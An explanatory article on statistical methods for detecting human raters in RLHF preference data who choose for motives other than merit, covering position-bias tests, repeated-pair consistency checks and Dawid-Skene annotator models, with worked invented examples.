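# Detecting Motive-Driven Raters in Human Feedback with Statistical Annotator Models

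## What a motive-driven rating is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. A company shows a worker two responses to one prompt and asks which is better. The worker is a *rater* (many papers write "annotator"), the two responses form a *preference pair*, and large collections of these choices shape what a chatbot writes. The method assumes that raters choose on *merit*, meaning how good a response is by the standard the company asked them to apply. But a rater may pick a response because doing so earns them money, saves reading, or helps a cause. A *motive* is anything other than merit that leads a rater to choose a response, and a rating made this way is *motive-driven*.

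A single motive-driven rating looks the same as an honest one because the record shows only the rater's choice. Analysts therefore look for patterns across many ratings. Statistical annotator models do this formally by using many raters' choices to estimate how each rater tends to err or lean.

### From a click to a trained system

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank outputs. Second, where several raters judged the same output, the company combines their judgements, for instance by majority. Third, it fits a *reward model*, which can score any output. Fourth, it uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Some related methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train on the raters' choices without a separate reward model, but faults in those choices affect the language model under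 either approach.

The step from choices to scores usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and A has a 69% chance of being preferred. Equal scores give 50%. Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation. If a share p of raters prefer A, the implied difference is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.8 when p is 69%.

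The same arithmetic shows why some faults in the ratings do more harm than others. Suppose answer A is short, answer B is long, and A is slightly better, with a true gap of 0.4. Honest raters choose A about 60% of the time. If 30% of the raters click at random, A's share drops to 57% and the fitted gap to 0.28, but A still leads. If the same 30% always pick the longer answer instead, A's share falls to 42% and the fitted gap becomes −0.33, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher. Hiring more raters from the same mixture makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

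*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains why averaging may not remove the effect of stress on raters' judgements. Averaging weakens shifts in judgement that are independent and centred on a stable preference, because they act like label noise. Shifts that persist in one direction survive averaging, even when each rater shifts independently of the others. Reinforcement learning then pushes the system towards whatever the reward model rewards, including the shift, and can enlarge it. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but does not measure the effect of stress. The mechanism has better support from an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which the paper cites. They found that raters tend to prefer responses that match a user's views, which helps to explain why chatbots flatter their users.

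### The demon and the bonus

Philosophers have studied a close relative of the motive-driven rating. In one example, a demon threatens to punish anyone who does not admire it. The threat seems to give everyone an excellent reason to admire the demon, but it does not make the demon admirable. Such a consideration is usually called a *wrong-kind reason*, which favours approving of a thing without bearing on whether the thing deserves approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes Roger Crisp's version, in which the demon demands that you desire a cup of mud. In Heuer (2018), *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, the demon demands admiration for a worthless object. All these cases are a problem for theories that define the good as whatever we have reason to approve of, because a careless version of that definition would count the mud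 as good just because of the demon's threat.

A case in Lord and Sylvan (2019), in *Reasons*, is closer to paid rating. A teacher offers a bored schoolboy in the Louvre extra credit if he shows some appreciation for the Mona Lisa. The painting deserves appreciation, but the boy's reason is of the wrong kind, because the teacher could have offered the same credit for appreciating a saucer of mud. Likewise, a rater who wants a bonus can choose the better answer for the wrong kind of reason.

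Some philosophers think the demon's threat is only a reason to *try* to admire the demon, or to bring the admiration about in some other way, such as hypnosis, and not a reason to admire it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem* sets out this view. These philosophers similarly say that the prospect of heaven in Pascal's wager gives Pascal a reason to get himself to believe in God, but no reason to believe. Joseph Raz lends the view some support with the psychological observation that we can follow ordinary reasons directly, whereas thinking hard about the demon's threat makes a person want to admire the demon without producing any admiration.

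The difficulty with this position is that it implies a great many people confuse two sorts of reason, and a defender of the definition of value does not need so strong a claim. The defender can grant that threats and payments can be reasons for an attitude, but add that they do not affect whether the attitude is correct, much as a bribe does not change which moves are legal in a game.

This dispute matters less for ratings than one might expect. Both camps can accept that a bonus may be a good reason to click on an answer but is no reason to think it better, and clicks are what the company collects. The demon wants admiration, which nobody can produce on demand. A rater can click on an answer for money as easily as for its merit, so the psychological obstacle Raz describes never arises.

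It is unclear whether actions such as clicking can have wrong-kind reasons in the philosophers' sense. Heuer denies that the distinction between right-kind and wrong-kind reasons extends to reasons for action in general. Lord and Sylvan apply it to any activity that has a standard of correctness. For example, a Boy Scout paid $20 to tie a knot badly has a real reason to do so, but the money has no bearing on whether the result is a half hitch. An analyst of ratings needs only this narrower notion, because rating is an activity and the instructions set its standard.

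Wrong-kind reasons sometimes concern the object's own features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Berys Gaut, a comedy full of hilarious jokes so cruel that the audience refuses to laugh. Cruelty is a property of the jokes and a reason not to be amused, but on one view it has nothing to do with how funny they are. The length of an answer can work the same way. If someone pays raters for choosing long answers, length becomes a reason to choose an answer. Another rater may sincerely think that length makes the answer better. Finding that a rater responds to length therefore doesn't show which of these reasons the rater has.

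### Motives and the patterns they leave

This section separates four motives because each should leave a different pattern in the data. The table also includes honest taste and random error, which are most easily confused with these motives.

| What lies behind the choice | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Saving effort | Choices follow cheap cues such as screen position; answers come fast; merit makes little difference even on easy pairs |
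| Matching a reviewer for pay | Choices follow the reviewer's known tastes; the lean weakens when the bonus stops or raters cannot guess the reviewer's view |
| Promoting a side | Ordinary choices on most prompts, with a lean where the side's interests come up; raters with opposite stakes lean in opposite directions |
| Steering the future model | Choices against merit, clearest where merit is obvious, or a steady push for content the rater wants the model to adopt |
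| Honest taste | A stable lean that is the same with or without a bonus |
| Random error | Mistakes with no direction, most frequent when the two responses are close in merit |

The clearest recent evidence is for the motive of saving effort. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that firms working for OpenAI dismissed several contractors for using AI to do work meant to supply human judgement. One of them, who shared an apparent termination letter, spoke of needing "a little boost". Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. Pay schemes can encourage such shortcuts. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a paper on measuring agreement between annotators, notes that a flat rate per item rewards speed, because slow, careful workers earn a very low effective wage. It also warns that tight deadlines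 may inflate agreement for the wrong reasons. Raters who take the same shortcut will agree with one another, so several who paste their pairs into the same chatbot may look careful and unusually consistent.

Quality control can unintentionally give raters a financial motive to match a reviewer. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), checking raters against experts is currently the industry's main method of quality control, and some schemes tie pay to the result. In an experiment in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 raters recruited through the platform Prolific could earn a bonus by answering every "golden question" correctly. For half of them, these were real preference pairs for which a reward model's confidence in the answer exceeded 99.99%. On pairs that clear, a rater earns the bonus by reading carefully, so the motive does little damage.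 It does more damage when the check covers questions on which competent people differ, because the easiest way to pass is then to guess what the checker likes.

There is good evidence that raters feel this pressure. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and concluded that workers in insecure jobs put compliance with the client above their own judgement to avoid financial penalties. Workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk often report that departing from instructions leads to rejected payments. In 2025, AWU-CWA, a technology workers' union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers. They found that 31% had been suspended, in most cases without pay, and 86% found the criteria for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear. A former worker for the platform Outlier complained that its managers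 liked to call subjective projects objective. The union recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. They also measure the threat of penalties rather than the number of answers that raters changed because of it. Still, workers who can lose a month's income without explanation have a strong incentive to work out what reviewers want.

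Promoting a side differs from this in where the reward comes from. For example, a rater who owns shares in a drug company might favour one of two answers about its best-selling product, even though nobody at the rating firm pays for that choice. The same rater may do excellent work on prompts about cooking or tax law, so an average over all prompts would hide the bias almost completely.

A motive-driven rater tries to influence how the model will behave after training. Cox spoke to an anonymous contractor with experience at various AI companies, who said they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst output, in order to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. The account mixes two motives, which together produce a recognisable pattern. Suppose careful raters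 choose the better answer in 90 of 100 easy pairs. Someone who clicks at random will choose it in about 50, and someone who reverses every careful judgement will choose it in about 10. A rater who does each half of the time will choose it in about 30. If the better answer appears equally often on each side, laziness alone does not produce a score reliably below 50, because picking the worse answer on purpose requires reading both.

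The kind of stress Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe belongs in neither group. A tired or distressed rater may consistently lean in one direction without wanting anything from the choice. In the pooled data, this lean can look like a motive, which is one reason to be cautious about accusing raters.

### Ana, Ben and Caro

An invented example illustrates the hardest of these distinctions. Three raters each compare the same 100 pairs of answers. Each pair has a long answer and a short one, with the long answer on the left in 50 pairs and on the right in the other 50. Raters earn a bonus each time their choice matches a reviewer's, and they all know that the reviewer favours long answers.

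Ana thinks long answers are usually better because they explain more. She picks the long answer in 80 of the 100 pairs and the short one in the other 20, where the extra length is padding. Ben finds most long answers bloated and would pick the long one in only 40 pairs if he followed his own opinion. But he wants the bonus and expects the reviewer to choose the long answer unless it is obviously padded, so he makes the same 100 choices as Ana. Caro always clicks on the left, so she picks the long answer in 50 pairs.

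Together the three raters choose the long answer in 210 of 300 comparisons, or 70%. A Bradley-Terry model with length as its only feature would score long answers 0.85 higher than short ones. Caro is the easiest to catch, and a sensible analyst would remove her, but this raises the share to 80% and the score gap to 1.39. Her ratings had been reducing the overall bias towards length, so a check that finds only careless raters makes the reward model more biased towards long answers.

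If Ben had followed his own judgement, he and Ana together would have chosen the long answer 60% of the time, for a lead of 0.41. The bonus raised that lead to 1.39. This effect is easy to calculate only because the example stipulates what Ben thinks. A real dataset would contain two identical columns of choices, and no statistic computed from those choices alone could distinguish Ana from Ben.

### What raters are supposed to supply

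Whether Ben has done anything wrong depends on what the company wanted from him. Coyne distinguishes three things that developers want from raters, and developers often don't say which one they mean.

On the *extension* model, raters apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI's InstructGPT project largely followed this model. Its researchers said they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. If the reviewer speaks for the designers, Ben's guessing is close to what he was hired to do, and Ana's sincere opinion counts only where it matches the designers'. If the liking for long answers is the reviewer's personal quirk, Ben is adding that quirk to the ratings.

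The *evidence* model treats a rater as an independent source of information, whether about facts or about what a community thinks. Anthropic took roughly this approach in an early project, where it let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Under this model, Ben's ratings are close to worthless because he repeats the reviewer's opinion and the company counts it as independent evidence.

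On the *authority* model, raters have some standing to decide how the system should behave, as members of a group that represents the public. Ana's taste for length then counts because it is hers, while Ben has in effect sold his vote. Voters may consider their own interests, so a rater who favours her own side is not obviously breaking the rules. A rater who thinks about the future model is not obviously breaking them either, since one of the questions Coyne associates with the authority model is whether the system should be able to produce a given output at all.

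Raters often have to guess from their instructions which of these roles they have. InstructGPT's raters were instructed to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could read this as an appeal to company policy, to community standards or to personal judgement. Someone in Ben's position might sincerely conclude that his task was to predict the reviewer's judgement, and he would then have done so even without the bonus.

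## Checking position and consistency

Caro's habit of clicking on the left doesn't depend on what the answers say, so an analyst can detect it without knowing which answer in a pair is better. The same is true of random clicking. Checking for these habits first is sensible because it doesn't require an expert, but it does require records that a company has to plan before rating begins.

### What to record

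| Record | What it allows an analyst to do |
|---|---|
| Rater identity | Group choices by person, which every check on individual raters requires |
| Order shown | Test for a habit of clicking on one side |
| Time | Spot very fast answers and put repeated judgements in sequence |
| Pay rule, with the date of any change | Compare choices made under different rewards |
| Repeated pairs | Measure how often a rater agrees with their own earlier choice |
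| Overlap between raters | Compare several people's choices on the same pair |

Many well-known datasets don't meet the requirement in the first row. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most early RLHF datasets lack stable identifiers for raters or much information about them. Three public datasets do better, though each suits only some of the checks.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 people who held 8,011 conversations with chatbots and scored 68,371 responses. Every score has a pseudonymous rater ID linked to a detailed profile. But participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same response.

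MultiPref is closer to commercial rating work. It contains 10,461 preference pairs with four judgements each, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), there were 227 raters, and the dataset includes the time they spent. The data on each rater are limited. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) divided the judgements into an earlier and a later part, and only 80 raters had at least 50 in the earlier part and 10 in the later.

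*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to each score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Raters saw one prompt at a time and never scored the same prompt twice, so the data can't show whether a rater favors the left or right side, or whether they would give a repeated prompt the same score.

The pay rule is easy to forget because it is in a contract, not the data file. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, so the participants had no financial reason to prefer one response over another.

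### The left-hand habit

The company should flip a coin for each rater and each pair to decide which response goes on the left. A rater who ignores position will then pick the left-hand response in about half of all pairs, whatever their tastes, because the response they prefer will be on the left about half the time. This may not hold without randomisation. For example, if the company always shows its newest model on the left, Caro will appear to prefer that model.

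Suppose a rater picks the left-hand response in 120 of 200 pairs. A rater with no preference for either side would average 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07, so this rater is z = (120 − 100) / 7.07 = 2.83 standard deviations above the average. A rater with no preference would land at least that far from 100, in either direction, with probability about 0.005.

When a company checks 1,000 honest raters, about five will look this suspicious by chance. If ten more raters really do favour the left 60% of the time, about half of them will reach 120 left-hand choices, so roughly half of the people flagged will be innocent. Raising the cut-off to 129 keeps the chance of even one false flag among the thousand to about 5%, but a rater with a true 60% habit would reach it only 11% of the time. Collecting more data works better. Over 1,000 pairs, the same rater would average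 600 left-hand choices, more than six standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance.

An analyst who wants to correct for the habit as well as detect it can add a term for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater i picks the left-hand response) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(left) − r(right) + b_i))

Here b_i is the rater's pull towards the left, and zero means no pull. If a rater chooses the left response 60% of the time when the two are equally good, b_i = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, which is as large as the gap in merit between the short and long answers in the earlier example. Such a rater would choose the slightly better answer 69% of the time when it was on the left and only 50% of the time when it was on the right. On a mixture of close and clear pairs, an overall rate of 60% implies a larger b_i, because the pull rarely changes the choice when one answer is obviously better.

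Showing each pair in both orders separates the effect of content from the effect of position. Suppose that over many similar pairs a rater picks response A 80% of the time when it is on the left and 50% of the time when it is on the right. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the rater's preference for the left-hand response is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 when A is on the left and ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 when B is on the left. Half the difference between these numbers, 0.69, is the effect of content, and half their sum, also 0.69, is the effect of position. Without the position effect, the rater would choose A 67% of the time.

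*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) gives an example of what happens without this separation, although its evaluator was a small neural network, not a person. Kirin trained the network to pick which of two replies a human had preferred, then tested it with the preferred reply always first. It scored 94.9%. With the replies swapped it scored 19.2%, because it favoured whichever reply came first in about three quarters of pairs. Averaging over both orders gave 64.7%. An earlier check on 100 swapped pairs had missed the problem. The scores moved in opposite directions after the swap, which showed that the network responded to content but could not reveal a constant bonus for the first reply.

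People in a well-run study showed a much milder effect. Kirk and colleagues had participants talk to four chatbots in four panels, with the positions randomised, and rank them. Participants ranked the chatbots in the four panels first 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6% of the time, against an expected 25% each, and only the last panel's advantage was statistically significant. This average could arise because everyone leans slightly towards the last panel, or because about 5% of the rankings come from people who always put it first. A statistical model needs a term for each rater to distinguish these explanations.

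The researchers also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, play the part of each participant. When it ranked the human conversations, it put the first-listed chatbot top 33.8% of the time and the last-listed 15.0%. A rater who pastes pairs into a chatbot may therefore submit ratings that show a position bias the rater does not have.

### Asking the same question twice

A rater who clicks at random favours neither side and so passes the position check. To find such a rater, the company can show the rater some pairs a second time and count how often the two choices match.

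*How Humans Help LLMs* offers a model of what to expect. On a share η of pairs the rater is careful, and on the rest the rater guesses as if tossing a coin. Two choices on a guessed pair match half the time. Careful raters can also change their minds, and the model gives them a matching rate of 1 − δ/2, where δ is 0 for someone who never wavers and 1 for someone whose second answer is unrelated to the first. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

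P(match) = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, a rater who is careful on every pair matches 95% of the time, one who is careful on 80% of pairs matches 86% of the time, and a pure guesser matches 50% of the time.

The formula assumes that a rater who judges a pair carefully the first time will do so again. If the rater's attention varies independently between showings, the rater is careful both times for only a fraction η² of pairs, and the matching rate for η = 0.8 falls from 86% to 79%. An analyst who applied the original formula to that 79% would conclude that the rater was careful on only 64% of pairs.

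Because Caro always clicks on the left, she repeats her earlier choice whenever the company shows a pair again in the same order and reverses it whenever the company swaps the sides. The company can detect her by swapping half of the repeats and scoring the swapped and unswapped pairs separately. A single pooled score would be 50%, which would make her look like a random clicker.

The usual alternative is for an expert to judge a sample of each rater's work. But careful people disagree about close pairs, so a mismatch with the expert is weak evidence of carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how well such a review could do at best on four preference datasets, assuming the reviewer knows what share of people would prefer each response. On three of them, the reviewer would have to inspect about 100 to 500 samples per rater to bring errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth needs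 far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. A weekly review of someone who produces 1,000 ratings a week would mean checking several hundred of them, and a company that can afford that could have the experts do the rating instead.

A simple count of agreements with the expert can do much worse than this ideal. Suppose the company wants to distinguish a fully careful rater from one who is careful on 80% of pairs, with the two error rates adding up to about 10%. Under the paper's model, this takes about 190 inspected pairs if the rater and the expert, when careful, each choose the better answer 95% of the time, and about 10,000 if they each choose it only 70% of the time.

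Repeats can be far more efficient. For the same task, the matching formula implies about 50 repeats when δ = 0.02, 110 when δ = 0.1 and 200 when δ = 0.2. Each repeat also requires only a second rating by the same person. But the advantage depends on careful people disagreeing with themselves much less than with one another.

Some evidence suggests that raters often disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 73.9% for answers they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for those they had called "slightly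 better".

Taken at face value, a matching rate of 68% could come from a rater who is careful on 36% of pairs, never wavers on those and guesses on the rest, or from one who is careful on every pair but has δ = 0.64. The matching rate determines only the product η(1 − δ), so repeats alone cannot separate carelessness from honest indecision. If δ were 0.64, the task that took 110 repeats at δ = 0.1 would take about 1,900.

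The study is too small to determine the agreement rate precisely. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the confidence interval would run from about 57% to 79%. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a mismatch, so a forced choice would probably have produced more agreement. Still, people can be inconsistent within a single sitting. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants to both score and rank four chatbots, the two methods agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

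### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings do not record a preference. They build on survey research from the 1960s, in which people often gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question when asked again months later. They call an answer from someone with no real opinion a *non-attitude*. A *constructed preference* is an opinion the rater forms on the spot from whatever happens to stand out. A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the task or a rater who has misread it.

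Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms deliberately repeats prompts, so the researchers searched for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They measured similarity with a language model, on a scale where 1 means identical, and set the threshold at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The median rater's own rate was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

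The two PRISM figures are hard to reconcile, but the 19.9% figure is safer to use. A robustness check in the paper's appendix uses the same threshold but finds 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, and the median of 56.4% seems to come from this wider pool. PRISM participants scored up to four different models' responses to each opening prompt. If the wider pool includes those responses, many of the "inconsistencies" are people rating a good answer above a bad one, as the study asked them to do.

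The researchers then narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. After reading the 44 pairs, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classed all 18 pairs involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody has a stable view about a greeting.

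These 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores differed by 15 points or more. Some may not be reversals over time, because after the opening turn PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model side by side, and a model can produce the same text twice. One of the 44 is a reply to a thank-you message that mentions the user's investments, which is more likely to have appeared twice on one screen than in two separate conversations. A rater who gives 100 and 50 to identical responses shown side by side is probably being careless rather than changing their mind.

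PluriHarms can be used to test whether raters score a request consistently when its wording changes. The 673 observations there come from only seven pairs of prompts. A single researcher judged three of these pairs to be the same request in different words, though some raters may have seen real differences between them. On those three pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time and by 16 to 30 points another 12.5% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was plainly worse, and 7.9% of the time a rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. In a small follow-up survey, about 13% of 15 participants changed a score by 15 points or more when only the wording changed.

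The paper's most quoted results concern the effects of a company filtering out inconsistent raters. The researchers calculated an "inconsistency ratio" for each rater on each theme, such as child harm, by dividing the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores. Raters in the more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those in the other half, and across raters the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. The paper concludes that inconsistency pushes ratings towards leniency and does not merely add noise.

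That conclusion is open to doubt because the ratio compares scores for different prompts, not repeated scores for the same prompt. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous. A rater who gives 95 to everything that mentions children will have a lower ratio and a higher average than one who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones. The careful rater may be the better one, but a filter on this ratio would remove them first.

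The abstract also appears to overstate two effects of filtering. It reports that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 is the gap between the two halves, and dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6. It also reports that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes simulations that drew five raters at a time and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only consistent raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only inconsistent raters flipped 11. The 18.6% figure appears to combine the two comparisons, which total 28 flips, or 18.7%. A change in one verdict in nine would still matter to a company that trains a safety system on five ratings per prompt.

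Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections. One is that better statistical models, with extra parameters for each rater, could account for the inconsistency. They reply that a rater with no opinion and a rater whose opinion depends on the wording need different treatment, and that a single noise parameter would not distinguish them. A second objection is that errors average out over many ratings. They answer that these errors lean in one direction, but this answer relies on the disputed ratio. A third is that raters are simply inattentive. They respond that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the type of content. This suggests inattention is an incomplete explanation, although people who pass an attention check can still lose focus later. The researchers also found that demographic and psychological traits predict almost none of the inconsistency,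 so a company cannot avoid it by recruiting different people.

In response to the objection about cost, they recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. By the calculations above, 20 repeats are enough to detect a rater who always guesses, but not to reliably distinguish a rater who is careful 80% of the time from one who is always careful. They concede that human ratings may become less central to AI training, though they expect them to remain important for safety and evaluation. They also agree that nobody knows how common these problems are across the industry, and that it is still an open question whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

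### Who passes and who fails

The table shows the results of the two checks for Ana, Ben, Caro and two new raters. The matching rates for Ana and Ben are invented, on the assumption that Ana changes her mind about some close pairs while Ben's guesses about the reviewer stay the same.

| Rater | Left-hand choices in 100 pairs | Match on repeats, same order | Match on repeats, sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
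| Ana, who sincerely likes long answers | about 50 | 90% | 90% |
| Ben, who follows the reviewer for the bonus | about 50 | 98% | 98% |
| Caro, who always clicks on the left | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| A random clicker | about 50 | about 50% | about 50% |
| An honest rater with unsettled views | about 50 | 68% | 68% |

Caro's 100 left-hand choices put her ten standard deviations above the expected 50. Ben passes every check because he consistently chooses the long answer unless it is obviously padded, whatever the day or the answer's position. Rewording the question would not catch him either, as long as he still knew what the reviewer liked, because he reads "better" as "what the reviewer will choose". Ghafouri and colleagues concede a similar blind spot, since a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly reliable while answering a different question from everyone else.

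By contrast, any cut-off strict enough to remove raters who guess on a large share of pairs is likely to remove an honest rater with unsettled views too. Removing such a rater can strengthen a bias, as removing Caro did. Suppose six such raters choose the long answer half the time, while four raters like Ben choose it 80% of the time. Dropping everyone who matches less than 80% of the time raises the share of long choices from 62% to 80%, and the score gap from 0.49 to 1.39.

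Low consistency is therefore a reason to look at the pairs before blaming the rater. Indecision is the more likely explanation if the rater's answers are consistent on clear pairs and vary only on close ones, but a rater who is equally inconsistent on both is probably not reading. High consistency deserves less trust than it usually gets, because a rater who always picks the longer answer will get a perfect score without reading either one. This is a particular concern where a company ties pay to consistency, as in the contracts that *How Humans Help LLMs* analyses.

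## Fitting a model of each rater's errors

The checks so far examine one rater at a time, and Ben passes them all. When several people judge the same pairs, an analyst can also use the pattern of who agrees with whom as evidence about who tends to be right, even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to use that evidence. They applied their method to patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true response may be unavailable.

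### The Dawid-Skene model

The model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes. For a preference pair, the label could be 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. Each rater has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true label. The model also assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once the true label is fixed, one rater's answer gives no information about another's.

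Let d(k) be the share of items whose true label is k, and let A_m(v, k) be the probability that rater m answers v when the true label is k. The probability of the votes v_1 to v_M on one item is

P(v_1, …, v_M) = Σ_k d(k) × A_1(v_1, k) × … × A_M(v_M, k)

Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their ratings are conditionally independent. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities over all items, and we fit the model by finding the values of d and A that maximize it.

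An analyst needs the true labels to measure the raters' errors, but inferring those labels requires the error rates. Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates.

The expectation step treats the confusion matrices as known and calculates the probability of each true label. Suppose raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 vote 1, 0 and 0, and the two labels are equally common. If the true label is 1, these votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is 0, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the true label is 1 is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although the majority voted 0.

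The maximisation step treats those probabilities as fractions of a label and recalculates the error rates. On this item, the first rater is credited with 0.8 of a correct answer and the other two with 0.2 each. On an item where all three vote 1, the same calculation gives a 0.95 probability that the true label is 1, so each rater is credited with 0.95. If the dataset were split equally between these two kinds of item, the first rater's accuracy would move from 0.9 to 0.88 and the others' from 0.6 to 0.58. With full confusion matrices, the analyst averages separately for each true label.

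The analyst repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, warn that the algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a local peak of the likelihood, so the starting point matters. Analysts commonly start from the majority vote. The paper also reports error rates on tasks with known answers. Compared with majority voting, Dawid-Skene reduced the error rate from 10.3% to 7.3% on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, and from 21.3% to 12.0% on a dataset called Bluebird.

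### Reading a confusion matrix

The labels an analyst chooses determine what a confusion matrix can show. With the labels "left is better" and "right is better", a bias towards one label is a position habit like Caro's. With "the longer response is better" and "the shorter response is better", it shows a preference based on length.

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, condense a two-label matrix into one number. Let α be the probability that the rater gives label 1 when 1 is true, and β the probability that the rater gives label 0 when 0 is true. The spammer score is

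S = (α + β − 1)²

A perfect rater scores 1, and a *spammer*, someone whose answers do not depend on the true label, scores 0. The table gives invented examples in which each label is true half the time.

| Rater | Picks long when long is better (α) | Picks short when short is better (β) | Accuracy | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Clicks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
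| Always picks the longer response | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reads, but leans towards length | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Usually picks the worse response | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The score alone cannot distinguish a random clicker from someone who always picks the longer response, but the difference α − β can, because it is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Squaring also hides the direction of a rater's errors. The last row could be the contractor who mixed random clicking with sabotage, but it has the same score as an honest rater who is right 70% of the time. An analyst looking for sabotage should therefore check whether α + β − 1 is negative. Raykar and Yu do not count reversed raters as spammers, because the model can flip their answers and use them.

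For C labels, the score compares the answers a rater gives under each pair of true labels:

S = [1 / (C(C − 1))] × Σ_{c<c′} Σ_k (α_ck − α_c′k)²

Here α_ck is the probability of answering k when c is true. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) provides two real matrices from an online game in which players sorted phrases in a text into four classes. One player, who had admitted to spamming, gave the most common class at least 92% of the time, whatever the true class was. A player with a good reputation was right between 72% and 96% of the time, depending on the class. By the formula above, the spammer scores 0.002 and the good player 0.66. Accuracy is a poorer guide, because a rater who always chooses a common class is often correct. The game's seven confessed spammers had a median accuracy of 55%.

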